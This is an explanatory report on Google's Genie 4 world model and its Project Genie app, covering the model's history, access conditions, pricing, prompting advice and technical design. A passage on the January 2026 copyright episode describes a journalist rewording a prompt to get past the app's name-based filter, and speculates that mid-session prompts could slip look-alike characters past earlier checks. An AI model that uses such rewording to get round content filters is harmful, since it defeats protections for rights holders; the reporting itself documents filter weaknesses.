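# Google's release of Genie 4 to AI Ultra subscribers

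## What Genie 4 and Project Genie are

On 18 November 2026, Google opened Genie 4 to eligible subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its top consumer AI plan. Genie 4 is an AI model that generates a world, in picture and sound, while a person moves through it. Subscribers reach it through Project Genie, a web app that Google has run since January. In *Genie 4 is now available*, Rivas and Kumar (2026) presented the release as a new version of that app, with real-time audio and editing.

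### World models, video generators and game engines

Genie 4 is a world model, an AI model that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to the actions of a user or another AI system. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interview with Shlomi Fruchter and Jack Parker-Holder, who jointly lead Genie's development, Fruchter explains that a world model learns about its environment by predicting what will happen next, given the actions someone is taking in it, much as a language model learns language by predicting the next word. The earlier Genie models predicted what the player would see.

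A world model differs from the two older kinds of software it resembles in how it handles a locked door. Suppose a player locks a wooden door, tries the handle, walks to the far end of the corridor and comes back.

A video generator could show all of this, but only as a finished clip made from the user's written description. Nobody watching can go back and try the door handle again. For that, the user has to write a new description and wait for a new clip, in which the door may well be a different colour. According to *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the first model of the line, video models take text and give the user control over the video as a whole, while world models take actions and give control over each frame, or still picture, in the moving image. Generating an environment step by step is generally harder than generating an entire video because inaccuracies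 accumulate along the way, according to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025).

A game engine, the software that runs a conventional video game, stores a record of the door's position in the corridor and whether it is locked, along with a rule that a locked door stays shut for anyone without the key. When the player walks away, the engine stops drawing the door but keeps the record, so the door is still locked whether the player returns after ten seconds or a week. This works because a developer built the door and wrote the rule beforehand.

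Genie keeps no such entry. Fruchter says in the interview that the model simulates everything "end to end, with no game engine running in the background". When the player comes back, the model generates the door again using only the world's description, the frames it has already produced, the player's inputs and whatever it learned in training about corridors and doors. The door may well look the same as before, but no stored record guarantees that it will.

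Demonstrations show this both succeeding and failing. heise online's *Genie 3* describes a Google video in which a character paints a wall, turns away, turns back and finds the paint where she left it. In *Genie 2*, Willison (2024) describes how Oasis, an AI-generated imitation of Minecraft by the companies Decart and Etched, lost the player's surroundings and made up new ones whenever the player looked straight up or down. A lock is probably a harder test than paint. Paint is visible in the frames, but a locked door can look exactly like an unlocked one, so the model would have to retain the fact from when the key turned.

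Some systems fall between a game engine and Genie: they generate a scene and then store it as a three-dimensional object. *Game Worlds on Tap*, a commentary on Genie 2, favors storage where control matters. It grants that Genie's method is a quick way to make a game, but points out that developers could not set the physics or the mechanics and had to accept inconsistent worlds. World Labs generates a 3D mesh, a stored model of the surfaces in a scene, which is more cumbersome but gives developers more control. Parker-Holder and Fruchter accept that methods with an explicit 3D representation also produce consistent, navigable spaces, but argue that worlds made frame by frame are far more dynamic. The door example suggests that each side has a point. A stored scene would keep the door in its place, but the lock would not work without added rules. Genie can show the door opening without anyone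 having built it, but may later be inconsistent about which way it opened.

### The model and the app

"Genie" refers to the models, and "Project Genie" refers to the app. People often confuse the two, but complaints about the app don't always apply to the model, because the app has never offered everything its model can do. When Google's AI research lab, Google DeepMind, announced Genie 3 in August 2025, the model could sustain a few minutes of continuous interaction. The app that made Genie 3 available to the public five months later stopped each session after 60 seconds.

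The models are also used outside the consumer app. DeepMind has tested its own AI agents in Genie worlds, and *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) reports that Genie has helped Waymo, the driverless-car company, to simulate road environments. In *Like 2021 with LLMs*, heise online's interview with Parker-Holder and the product manager Diego Rivas, the team appears to be thinking mainly about robotics and disaster simulation, and less about games on demand. Parker-Holder explains in Google's interview that letting an AI agent learn by trial and error in the real world would be dangerous and costly, so a simulated world gives it somewhere to practise.

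### Genie, Genie 2 and Genie 3

The idea is older than Genie. Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term "world model". These models usually needed training data that recorded the action taken between frames, such as pressing the "jump" button. Videos on the internet rarely have these labels.

The first Genie, which DeepMind presented in February 2024, avoided the problem. Bruce and colleagues trained it on 30,000 hours of internet video of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a flat scene, with no record of what the players had pressed. One part of the system compared successive frames and summarised the change between them using one of eight codes. With so few codes, each came to stand for a consistent kind of movement, so a player could steer by choosing among them. The researchers had not assigned meanings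 to the codes, so players had to learn what each one did by trying it, which the researchers likened to learning the buttons on a new controller.

This first model had about 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and produced roughly one frame per second, far too slow for play. It could take into account only 16 frames, so it had no information about a door that had been off the screen for longer than that. DeepMind did not release the trained model.

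Genie 2 followed on 4 December 2024 and moved to three-dimensional worlds. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that starts from a single image and responds to keyboard and mouse. It could correctly render parts of a scene when they came back into view, and it kept a world consistent for up to a minute, although most of the published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. In one demonstration, the researchers generated a forest scene with two houses, one with a red door and one with a blue door, and instructed SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in game worlds, to open each door. The published clips came from a version of the model that did not run in real time. A faster version ran in real time with lower image quality, but the public could not use either version.

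Genie 3, introduced on 5 August 2025, combined speed with picture quality. From a text prompt, it generated a world at 24 frames per second and 720p, a modest high-definition resolution, that stayed largely consistent for several minutes. Parker-Holder and Fruchter put the model's visual memory at up to one minute, so a player who returned to the locked door after two minutes would be outside the stated range.

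Genie 3 also introduced what DeepMind called promptable world events. Previously, a player could influence a world only by moving and acting in it. With Genie 3, the player could also type an instruction to change the weather or add an object or character. This partly made up for the narrow range of actions that agents could still perform themselves, a limitation DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement. DeepMind gave the model only to a small group of academics and creators.

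### The prototype of January 2026

Project Genie opened on 29 January 2026 to Google AI Ultra subscribers in the United States aged 18 or over, except those on the business version of the plan. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, called it an experimental research prototype for learning how people would use world models. It combined Genie 3 with Nano Banana Pro, Google's model for generating and editing images, and Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. The app had three modes.

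In the first, world sketching, the user described a character and a world in text, optionally adding uploaded or generated images, and chose how to move around, such as by walking, riding, driving or flying. Nano Banana Pro turned this into a preview image, which the user could edit before entering the world. The user also chose a first-person or third-person view at this stage. The January post doesn't describe a separate role for Gemini, but The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers for real-time AI* places it in this step, alongside Nano Banana Pro.

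Genie 3 handled world exploration. As the user moved, the model generated the path ahead in real time, and the user could adjust the camera along the way.

The third mode, world remixing, let users make a new world by building on the prompt of an existing one. They could pick the existing world from a gallery curated by Google or press a button to get one at random. Users could download videos of their explorations.

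The 60-second limit applied to every generated world. In the same post, Rivas and colleagues also wrote that worlds did not always look true to life or follow the prompt, the image or real-world physics, and that characters could be hard to control or slow to respond.

Google also said at launch that a few of the abilities announced with Genie 3 in August were "not yet included in this prototype", and gave promptable events as the one example. Genie 3 could change a running world in response to a typed instruction, but subscribers could not do this through the app. In January, a user facing the locked door could not open it by typing an instruction. They could leave the world, rewrite its prompt and start again, but they might not get the same corridor. Google did not publish a full list of what it had held back, so promptable events are the only ability known to be missing.

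### Street View, the Genie 4 preview and the subscriber release

On 19 May 2026, Google began gradually rolling out Project Genie to eligible adult subscribers to its $200 Ultra plan worldwide. The same day, it connected the app to Street View, the street-level photographs in Google Maps. Users could now tap a map pin, pick a place, optionally choose a visual style, and describe a character. Rivas and colleagues suggested visiting the Golden Gate Bridge in the "Ocean World" style, which puts it underwater among schools of fish, or the Fort Worth Stockyards in Texas as they might have looked in the 1920s, in black and white.

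Subscribers could be anywhere, but they could only choose places in the United States. Google's post ties the Street View photographs to the world's starting location, and Genie generates what the player sees from there. The streets beyond that point may not match the real ones. DeepMind had said the previous August that Genie 3 could not reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy.

Google first released Genie 4 in late October 2026, as a research preview for selected testers. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like*, reports that it was Google's first real-time world model to generate its own sound, and that it builds on Gemini Omni, a Google video-generation model, to make its simulations look and behave more like the real world. Testers could change a world by typing while they were in it. Google still described the model as early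 and experimental.

Gangwar also writes that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, "double Genie 3's limit". Two minutes is double the one-minute reach of Genie 3's visual memory and the one-minute session length in the January app, but DeepMind had claimed that Genie 3 stayed generally consistent for several minutes.

When Google previewed Genie 4, it promised access to Ultra subscribers "in the coming weeks", and to early-access partners through its developer services. Subscribers got Genie 4 about three weeks later and could edit a world in real time, which the January prototype hadn't allowed.

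## Getting access and choosing a model

From 18 November, eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers could use Genie 4 in Project Genie, while subscribers to Google AI Pro, the $20-a-month plan below Ultra, could join a waitlist. The next day, Google added the model to the Gemini API, which lets developers send requests to Google's models from their own software, and to Google AI Studio, a website where developers can try the models.

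### Who counts as eligible

Google uses the word "eligible" but doesn't define it in the parts of the announcement quoted in らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), an article on a Japanese AI news site. Schock (2026) notes in *Genie 4* that Google also gives no prices or countries in the announcement. The conditions are on Google's subscription and help pages, most of which are older than the release.

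According to Google's help page *Get started with Project Genie*, as of late October, users must be at least 18 and sign in with a personal Google Account. They must also be somewhere Google offers Ultra. In May, Google listed Brazil, India, Japan, Nigeria and South Africa among those places, but not China or Russia. By September, Google was describing Project Genie on its plan page as available in more than 140 countries.

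It is harder to tell which version of Ultra a user needs. Since 19 May there have been two, at $100 and $200 a month. Google (2026) offered Project Genie only with the $200 version when it introduced the cheaper one, and Engadget's *The Google AI Ultra plan now starts at $100 a month* (2026) reported this limit directly under the headline. Google's later pages are vaguer. The September plan page lists Project Genie as a feature of Ultra, "starting at" $99.99, and a footnote adds only that it requires an Ultra plan. The October help page doesn't distinguish between the two versions.

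A $100 subscriber could conclude from either page that they qualify, and they may be right if Google has dropped the rule since May. But the May post is Google's clearest statement on the question, so it is safer for anyone buying Ultra for Genie 4 to assume that they need the $200 version. Google has also been slow to update these pages. One version of the plan page already lists Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in the same week as Genie 4, but still describes Project Genie as running on Genie 3.

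Ultra subscribers can share the plan's AI features with their family group at no extra cost, but members under 18 can't use Project Genie.

Pro members can join a waitlist on the Project Genie website. Until November, Google had offered the app only to Ultra subscribers, so the waitlist suggests that it plans to bring Project Genie to a much cheaper plan. In the sentences that らぼまる quotes, Google doesn't say when Pro members will get access or whether they will get both models. Meanwhile, they can look at other people's worlds in the app's gallery, which Google's October help page describes as open to people without access.

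An eligible subscriber may still have a poor connection to the model. Nkosi (2026), in *Genie 4 launches in Project Genie*, notes that Google doesn't say in its announcement whether sessions will run in data centres that serve Africa. According to *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google runs the developer version only from data centres in the United States, because the controls become noticeably jerky when a signal takes more than 150 milliseconds to travel there and back. If Project Genie works the same way, subscribers far from the United States will pay the same price but get less responsive controls.

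### Price and usage limits

The best available figure for the top version of Ultra is $200 a month. Google cut the price to $200 in May, listed it at $199.99 in September, and gave no new price with the November release. PetaPixel's *Google Unleashes Project Genie, Letting Users Create Virtual Worlds From Still Photos* (2026) gave $250 in January, before the cut. Subscribers can cancel at any time, but Google doesn't refund part of a month unless the law requires it, so someone who wants to try Genie 4 for an afternoon would normally pay for the whole month.

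Google hasn't said how many worlds a subscriber can make per day or month. The "20x" in its description of the $200 version refers to usage limits in the Gemini app and Antigravity, a tool for programmers, not to time in Project Genie. On the October help page, Google told users that they might have to queue when demand was high, and that they had 30 seconds to create a world once their turn came. Making worlds didn't use up AI credits, the prepaid units that Google charges for some of its other tools, because Project Genie was still an early research prototype. All of this predates Genie 4. The new model may cost more to run, and Google could limit it more tightly.

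The release on 19 November seems to have gone beyond the early-access partners promised the model in October, since Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) invites developers to get started and 凤凰网 describes ordinary paid tiers, with no free one. The lowest tier allows two sessions at once and 50 requests a day, and the highest of the three tiers that the site lists allows ten sessions and 1,000 requests.

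Google charges for output by the token, its unit for measuring what its models generate. Each frame counts as 240 tokens, so a world running at 24 frames per second produces 5,760 tokens per second. At $17.50 per million tokens, that costs about 10 cents per second, or $6.05 per minute. A developer pays about $12 for a session of the maximum two minutes, and would get about 33 minutes for the price of a month of Ultra.

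For someone who only wants to see what Genie 4 can do, the developer route may therefore be cheaper than subscribing. Google provides a starter app in AI Studio that newcomers can build on. However, closing the web page doesn't immediately stop the model from generating or Google from charging. The developer's software has to send an explicit command to end the session.

### What the release includes

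Subscribers got more than a new model in November. Rivas and Kumar presented the release as a new Project Genie experience, and it has four parts:

- Genie 4 itself, with sound and mid-session prompts, which are typed instructions that change a world while the user is exploring it.
- Upgrades to Genie 3, which subscribers can still choose.
- The Project Genie agent, a conversational assistant that helps users to design a world.
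- A community gallery, where users share worlds and remix one another's.

The upgrades to Genie 3 received less attention than Genie 4 but may matter just as much to subscribers. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) lists four. Sessions now last up to three minutes, three times as long as before. Users can also link worlds, which the site calls "world chaining", and start from a panorama. The site doesn't explain the fourth upgrade, "real-time events", but these are probably the promptable events missing from the January app.

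A 360-degree panorama shows the view in every direction from one spot. With an ordinary photograph, the model has to make up whatever was behind the camera. If a user takes a panorama in the middle of their living room, the sofa behind them should match the real one when they turn round in the generated world. The model still has to make up the hallway outside, which the panorama doesn't show.

AlternativeTo and 凤凰网 both mention linked worlds, but neither describes what happens when a user moves from one to the next. The user might keep the same character and items, or the second world might start afresh with only a smooth transition. The three-minute limit applies to each exploration, so a chain of worlds could presumably last longer, but Google hasn't given a maximum.

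### The three versions compared

The table compares the January prototype with the two models subscribers can now choose between. It marks the Genie 4 figures that Google has published only for developers, because the limits in Project Genie may be different.

| | January prototype (Genie 3) | Genie 3 since November | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | 60 seconds | Up to 3 minutes | No published figure for Project Genie; 2 minutes at most for developers |
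| Mid-session prompts | No | Yes, if "real-time events" means typed instructions | Yes |
| Sound | None | None | Background sound, effects and dialogue |
| Starting inputs | Text and images | Text, images, Street View (since May) and 360-degree panoramas | Text, images or both (developer version) |
| Linking worlds | No | Yes | Not among its reported features |

The biggest gap in the table is the time limit for a Genie 4 session in Project Genie. AlternativeTo and 凤凰网 both give the new three-minute limit for Genie 3, but neither gives one for Genie 4 in the app. Two other figures suggest it is about two minutes. Gangwar reported about two minutes of consistency in October, and 凤凰网 gives 120 seconds as the longest session a developer can run.

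Neither figure is necessarily the session limit for subscribers. The app may end a session well before the model loses consistency, as it did with Genie 3 in January, so Google might limit Genie 4 sessions to less than two minutes. Google has also advised developers that the picture is most coherent, and objects are most likely to persist, in the first 45 to 90 seconds. Until Google publishes a limit, it makes sense for subscribers to plan their worlds so that the most important parts come in the first minute.

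Picture resolution isn't in the table because it hasn't changed. Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds* gave the caps as 720p and 24 frames per second in January, and Google offers developers the same with Genie 4. Google calls Genie 4 its "most realistic and interactive world model yet", but any improvement in how its worlds look comes from what the model draws, such as more natural movement, rather than from a sharper picture.

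### Which model to choose

Schock says the main new features of Genie 4 are mid-session prompts and sound. But if AlternativeTo is right about real-time events, Genie 3 users can now change a running world too, and sound is the only feature in the table that Genie 4 clearly has and Genie 3 lacks. Genie 3 probably allows longer sessions, and only Genie 3 is reported to have panoramas and linked worlds. The case for Genie 4 therefore depends on its sound and on how much better its worlds look and behave, which a feature list can't show.

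Genie 3 is the better choice for a long walk, though the walk will be silent. At an ordinary pace, a character can walk about 250 metres in three minutes, compared with about 80 in the January app. That would be enough to walk the length of a village street, and the user could then link a second world to continue into the countryside.

A Genie 3 session is now long enough for a user to lock the wooden door, explore for two and a half minutes and return, but the reported upgrades don't extend the model's one-minute visual memory. Genie 4 reportedly stays consistent for two minutes, so it might be the safer choice for a shorter trip, such as 90 seconds away and back, if the app allows a session that long.

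A scene with dialogue needs Genie 4, since Genie 3 generates no sound. Google says Genie 4 can make characters talk to each other and react aloud to events. A user could approach a market stall, listen to two traders argue over a price, and then type an instruction to start a thunderstorm and see how they respond. A scene like this can be over in a minute, so Genie 4's shorter session matters less than it would on a walk.

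Genie 3 is the better choice for anyone starting from a panorama, because the sources list panoramas only among its upgrades. Anyone who also wants sound could crop a single view from the panorama and give it to Genie 4 as an ordinary image, if Project Genie accepts the same inputs as the developer version. The scene would then have sound, but Genie 4 would have to make up the half behind the camera.

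## Building, publishing and remixing a world

After choosing a model, a subscriber describes a scene, checks a preview image and enters the world. The clearest account of these steps is Google's October help page. It predates Genie 4, but DeepMind's newer prompt guide suggests that the basic order hasn't changed. Since November, users can also work out the design in conversation with the Project Genie agent.

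### From a description to a world

The user begins with two text fields, one for the environment and one for the character. 9to5Google's *Google rolling out ‘Project Genie’ to generate playable worlds* shows that in January users described what the world looked like, then whether the character was "a person, animal, object, or something else". The character is whatever the user steers, and sample prompts from Google Labs, the company's site for experimental tools, include a shiba inu, a vintage roadster and a cardboard box with legs.

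The description also covers how the character moves. One sample prompt in 9to5Google describes a mountaineer who can jump and move in any direction.

The user then picks a first-person view, which shows what the character would see, or a third-person view, which shows the character from outside. The choice affects what the user needs to describe. Another of Google's samples, a surfing scene, mentions only the nose of the surfboard, which is about all a surfer would see of it.

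Users can also upload an image and add details in words. In *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*, McHugh-Johnson (2026) recommends a picture with the character in the centre and enough background to define the place. The reason is that users sometimes can't control their character. Google acknowledges this problem and suggests making the character more prominent in the photo or making a real-life scene more like a game. In *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, Bellan (2026) reports mixed results from trying real photographs in January.

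A user can also start by choosing a Street View location, pressing a dice button for a surprise world or, apparently only with Genie 3, uploading a 360-degree panorama.

The app generates a preview image from a text prompt. The user can add, change or remove parts of the image, and Bellan found that these edits mostly worked. Clicking "Next" generates the world, which takes a few moments. The session then starts automatically, so it's best to finish any corrections before clicking.

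### Why the first image matters

When the user enters, the preview is the only part of the world that exists. Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, explains that Genie 3 never generates areas the user doesn't visit or look at. The lab contrasts this with Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a real place from dozens or hundreds of photographs. A splat of a house can show the back wall accurately because someone photographed it, whereas Genie may have only a picture of the front and has to make up the back.

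The preview also affects the session well after its first moment, because the model bases each new frame on earlier ones. The image gives the model a visual style, a light source, a camera height and the character's size relative to the surroundings. If the preview shows a door without a lock, the model will probably keep showing it that way, even if the text mentions a lock. Adding the lock to the preview takes one edit and uses no session time.

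Anything outside the preview is less certain to appear as described. A user might describe a locked door around the corner and find only a blank wall, so it is safer to put important objects where the preview will show them and let the model generate the less important parts.

### Writing a better prompt

Google has published two sets of prompting advice. McHugh-Johnson's tips date from March, when the app ran only Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Genie* covers Genie 4 and adds advice on sound and live events. Both recommend short, direct sentences with concrete sensory details.

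The table shows a weak prompt, written for illustration, and a version that follows this advice.

| Field | Weak prompt | Stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A spooky old house where something terrible happened. | A photorealistic stone corridor in an old manor house at night. A heavy wooden door with a brass lock stands close by on the left. Candles light the walls. Rain taps on the windows. |
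| Character | A detective. | A detective in a long grey coat, seen from behind in third person. She walks slowly. Her boots click on the stone floor. |

"Something terrible happened" is backstory that gives the model nothing definite to draw. The stronger prompt replaces it with a corridor and a door. Placing the door "close by on the left" should make it visible in the preview, where the user can check that it has a lock. "Photorealistic" sets the style of the house, which could otherwise look like a cartoon.

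"Spooky" is vague, so the new version creates the mood with candlelight and rain. Google DeepMind recommends naming the lighting and the sounds of surfaces, such as rain on cobblestones, because these details shape both the picture and the native audio, which Genie 4 generates together with the picture. The new version includes the clicking boots for the same reason. In Genie 3 the boots would be silent, though the rain could still appear on the windows.

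The prompt now gives the detective a way of walking and a coat that makes her easier to recognise from one moment to the next. The phrase "seen from behind in third person" sets the camera. The app has had a button for this, but DeepMind now advises users to state the viewpoint in the prompt as well.

The stronger prompt doesn't mention the door opening. With Genie 4, the user can request that in a mid-session prompt. DeepMind recommends asking for one clear action or change at a time.

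A prompt written in short sentences can still be long. Google's cardboard-box sample has more than 150 words and specifies the toys on the table, the shadow under the box and a head-butt that pushes objects around. The roadster sample describes a car and a dusty alien landscape in fewer than 20 words. A longer prompt is useful when the user has a particular scene in mind, because a shorter one leaves more of the details to the model.

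In its FAQ, Google Labs recommends writing prompts in English, because results in other languages may be worse. Users who find this difficult can ask the Gemini app to rewrite a prompt.

### The Project Genie agent

Users can describe what they want to the new agent in ordinary conversation instead of writing the prompt themselves. The agent then uses other Google models to turn the description into visuals, a soundtrack and rules. Nano Banana Pro probably makes the visuals, since it produced the app's preview images in January.

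The agent does more than the Gemini app, which gives the user a better prompt but leaves them to build the world from it. In one conversation, a user could ask the agent for a detective story in a manor house, reject its first idea for the corridor and ask for slower music.

The agent works before and between sessions. Genie 4 generates the world, and a separate Gemini model can send instructions to Genie 4 while the user explores.

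The soundtrack is different from Genie 4's native audio. Music prepared before a session can set the mood but can't respond to what the player does. If the detective slams the door, the native audio has to produce the bang.

The rules are probably less strict than those of a conventional game. If a user tells the agent that a door opens only for a player who has found the key, that rule presumably reaches the model as an instruction, because Genie has no game engine to enforce it. The model may follow the rule most of the time but sometimes let a player through without the key.

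### The community gallery and remixes

Users can publish a finished world in the community gallery, which included *Villa Giallo* and *The Life of Ants* at launch. In January, Google chose the gallery's worlds itself, but by October it was describing the gallery as a place to see worlds that users had made. Example worlds from Google Labs include a living room that the player crosses as a cat on a robot vacuum cleaner, and a manor house with an ever-growing number of rooms.

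Google warns that generating a Project Genie world again from the same prompts can produce different results. If the gallery works this way, two visitors to *Villa Giallo* could start in the same place and find different rooms behind the same door. Everyone who downloads a video game level, by contrast, gets the same layout. To keep a particular visit, a user has to download the video.

In January, remixing a world meant building on the original's prompt. If that is still true, someone remixing *The Life of Ants* could move the ants to a kitchen floor without having to work out how to describe an ant's view of the world.

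The drawback is that a small change can have wide effects. A Genie remix generates the whole world again, so a user who changes only the colour of a door may also get a different corridor. A hobbyist modifying a conventional game can repaint the door and leave the rest of the building alone. Genie's preview image should reveal some of these changes before the user enters, but it shows only part of the world.

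Google hasn't set out moderation or ownership rules for the gallery on its October help page or in its Labs FAQ. Neither covers who owns a published world, whether its creator can stop others from remixing it, whether a remix has to credit the creator, or whether anyone checks a world before it appears. Users can flag an offensive clip or send Google a legal complaint, but Google doesn't give a deadline for dealing with either.

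Until Google publishes such rules, creators should be cautious about sharing a world they don't want others to alter. It also makes sense to keep a copy of the prompt and any original artwork in case of a dispute over who made what.

### Blocked content, privacy and watermarks

Google prohibits users from knowingly generating harmful, illegal or inappropriate content and has added precautions to protect minors and uploaded photos of people. Google Labs warns that it may suspend an account after repeated violations.

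Google says a world can fail to generate because of a banned prompt, heavy demand or an unsupported Street View location. Someone whose harmless prompt fails could try again later before rewriting it.

Uploading material also raises privacy concerns, because trained reviewers look at what people enter into Google's Labs tools. Google keeps this material for up to 18 months, stores it separately from the user's account, and uses automated tools to help remove details such as email addresses. Even so, Google Labs tells users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. A panorama of a living room could easily include family photographs or a letter on the table. Users can turn off their history in the tool's library, which keeps their future interactions out of human review and model training.

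All video and audio from Project Genie carries SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated media, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). People can't see or hear the watermark, but software can detect it. This could help identify a clip that someone passes off as real footage or as a recording of a conventional game. However, it can't show whether the clip infringes copyright.

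### The copyright episode of January 2026

The weaknesses of Google's copyright filters became clear in the week Project Genie opened. The Verge's *Google's AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs* describes how the journalist Jay Peters used early access to make worlds resembling Nintendo's *Super Mario 64*, *Metroid Prime* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*. In the Zelda world, the hero, Link, opened a paraglider when he jumped, as he does in the original game.

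The paraglider surprised Peters, who suggested that Genie had probably learned the move from videos of people playing *Breath of the Wild*. If so, a filter that checks only the prompt can't catch all copying, because the model may reproduce parts of a game that the user never mentioned.

The app did block *Kingdom Hearts*, a game series that features Disney characters. It refused Peters's first prompt, which named several of them. When Peters described the characters without naming them, the app produced a preview image with obvious look-alikes but refused to turn it into a world. This suggests that Google checked content at more than one stage.

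Disney's characters may have been better protected because Disney had already complained. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers* links the filtering of Disney-like worlds to a cease-and-desist letter Google received in December.

When Peters asked why Project Genie had not blocked the Nintendo worlds, Diego Rivas of Google DeepMind replied that it was an experimental prototype "designed to follow prompts a user provides" and that the company was monitoring it closely. Shortly before the article came out, the app stopped generating worlds based on *Super Mario 64* and showed a message citing the "interests of third-party content providers".

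ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reports that users were still posting clips with Mario, Link and Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog on social media, and that copyright holders were having some of them removed. The article concludes that the app had no specific safeguards against copying, but the *Kingdom Hearts* test shows that it had some, though they were patchy.

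IGN asked Nintendo for comment, but neither IGN nor Nintendo Life had a statement from the company. Nintendo Life speculated in *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) that Nintendo's lawyers might already have contacted Google.

Some of the press went beyond the evidence. Kotaku called the worlds illegal and treated the *Super Mario 64* block as a sign that Google knew they were. But a company may block material to avoid a dispute even if it doesn't accept that it has broken the law. Nintendo Life wrote that Google had trained Genie on YouTube videos, mostly without permission. Rivas had told The Verge only that the training data was "primarily" publicly available material from the web, which doesn't show where the game footage came from or whether anyone had agreed to its use.

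These tests all used Genie 3 in an app without mid-session prompts. With Genie 4, a user could pass the checks on the original prompt and the preview with an ordinary castle, then enter the world and type an instruction to add a plumber in a red cap. To stop this, Google would also have to filter what users type during a session or what the model generates in response. Remixing adds to the problem because other users can build on any look-alike world that gets into the gallery.

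## Moving through a world and why sessions are short

Players steer much as they would in a conventional video game. 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) describes a clip in which an early user steers a winged mouse with the W, A, S and D keys and can switch between first- and third-person views at any time.

After the key press, Genie generates the picture that would probably come next if the character stepped forward, because it has no game engine to move the character or check for walls. If the character stops at a wall, it does so because people in the training videos stopped at walls.

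Google hasn't published Genie 4's architecture, so the best guide to how a Genie model works is the 2024 paper on the first Genie. Google's statements about Genie 3 and Genie 4 describe some of what has changed since. Genie 4 may work differently at any of these steps.

### Inside the first Genie

The first Genie had three parts: a video tokenizer, a latent action model and a dynamics model.

The video tokenizer made pictures easier to predict. Each frame of the training videos was 160 by 90 pixels, or 14,400 pixels in total. The tokenizer divided each frame into roughly 900 patches, each four pixels wide, and replaced each patch with one of 1,024 codes, called tokens. Each token also carried some information about earlier frames.

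The latent action model produced the eight codes that players used as controls. "Latent" means that the model inferred the actions from the video. During training, one half of the model received the frames so far and the next frame, and output a code. The other half had to reconstruct the next frame using only the earlier frames and that code.

Suppose a character is standing at the edge of a platform. The second half can get the colour of the sky and the shape of the platform from the earlier frames, but those frames don't show whether the character is about to jump or walk off the edge. Only the code can pass that on, and because it has room for so little, training pushes the model to use it for what the player did.

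Bruce and colleagues tested whether the codes had consistent meanings by applying them to CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never encountered. They used the latent action model to label videos of an expert player with codes, then trained an AI agent to choose the same codes. The agent needed as few as 200 examples that included the real button presses to learn to translate codes into presses. It then completed as many levels as an agent trained entirely on the expert's button presses.

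*Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) compares two versions of a reimplementation of Genie, one that inferred the controls as latent actions and one that received the real actions. The first reproduced all seven of CoinRun's actions, but the second had better picture quality and more accurate controls. Latent actions are therefore most useful for internet video, where the real button presses are missing. Genie 2 and later models accept ordinary controls, but Google hasn't explained how Genie 4 learned to connect the W key with a step forward.

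The dynamics model predicted the next frame, and it accounted for about 10.1 billion of the system's 10.7 billion parameters. In training, the researchers hid at least half of the tokens in a video and had the model fill them in. During play, the parts worked together in a loop:

1. The player provided a starting image, and the tokenizer converted it into tokens.
2. The player chose one of the eight actions.
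3. The dynamics model used the tokens so far and the chosen action to predict the tokens of the next frame, filling them in over 25 passes.
4. The tokenizer's decoder turned those tokens back into a picture for the player.
5. The new tokens joined the history, and the player chose another action.

At this stage, the researchers discarded all of the latent action model except its table of eight codes, because the player now supplied the actions.

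The researchers programmed no rules about depth or perspective into the loop, but the model learned some of both. In one example, the foreground moved further than the background as the character walked, as it does when seen from a train window.

### What changed with Genie 3 and Genie 4

Genie 3 also generates its worlds one frame at a time, but much faster. Its 720p frames have 64 times as many pixels as those in the first Genie's training videos, and it produces 24 per second, compared with about one for the first Genie. That makes roughly 1,500 times as many pixels per second.

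It also has far more history to deal with. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that, for each new frame, the model has to take into account everything generated so far, which grows as the player explores. If the player returns to a place after a minute, the model has to find the relevant information from then, and it has to do this kind of work several times a second as new inputs arrive.

Google DeepMind calls Genie 3's consistency "an emergent capability", meaning that it arose from training and the team didn't build it in separately. In its example, the trees beside a Greek temple look the same 40 seconds into the session, although they have gone in and out of view. Because no one designed a mechanism to keep objects in place, it is hard to predict which ones will last.

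Less is known about Genie 4. According to 凤凰网, DeepMind research engineer Hang Qi said that a single model predicts Genie 4's picture and sound together. The team calls the overall system a "hybrid world model" that combines a language model with a diffusion model.

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a clear picture or video remains. The first Genie didn't work this way, but it also completed each frame gradually, over 25 passes. If Genie 4's diffusion model follows the usual approach for live video, the player's input and the earlier frames guide the removal of noise, and each finished frame then helps guide later ones.

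### Forty-two milliseconds per frame

At 24 frames per second, Genie has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame. An animation studio can spend hours on a single frame because the audience won't see the film for months, but Genie can't generate frames in advance because each frame depends on which keys the player presses.

The short time available for each frame limits how much the model can refine it. If the model used 25 passes per frame, as the first Genie did, each pass would have to take less than 1.7 milliseconds. With four passes, each could take about 10 milliseconds. Researchers therefore often train a fast model to imitate a slower one in only a few passes, although this may reduce quality.

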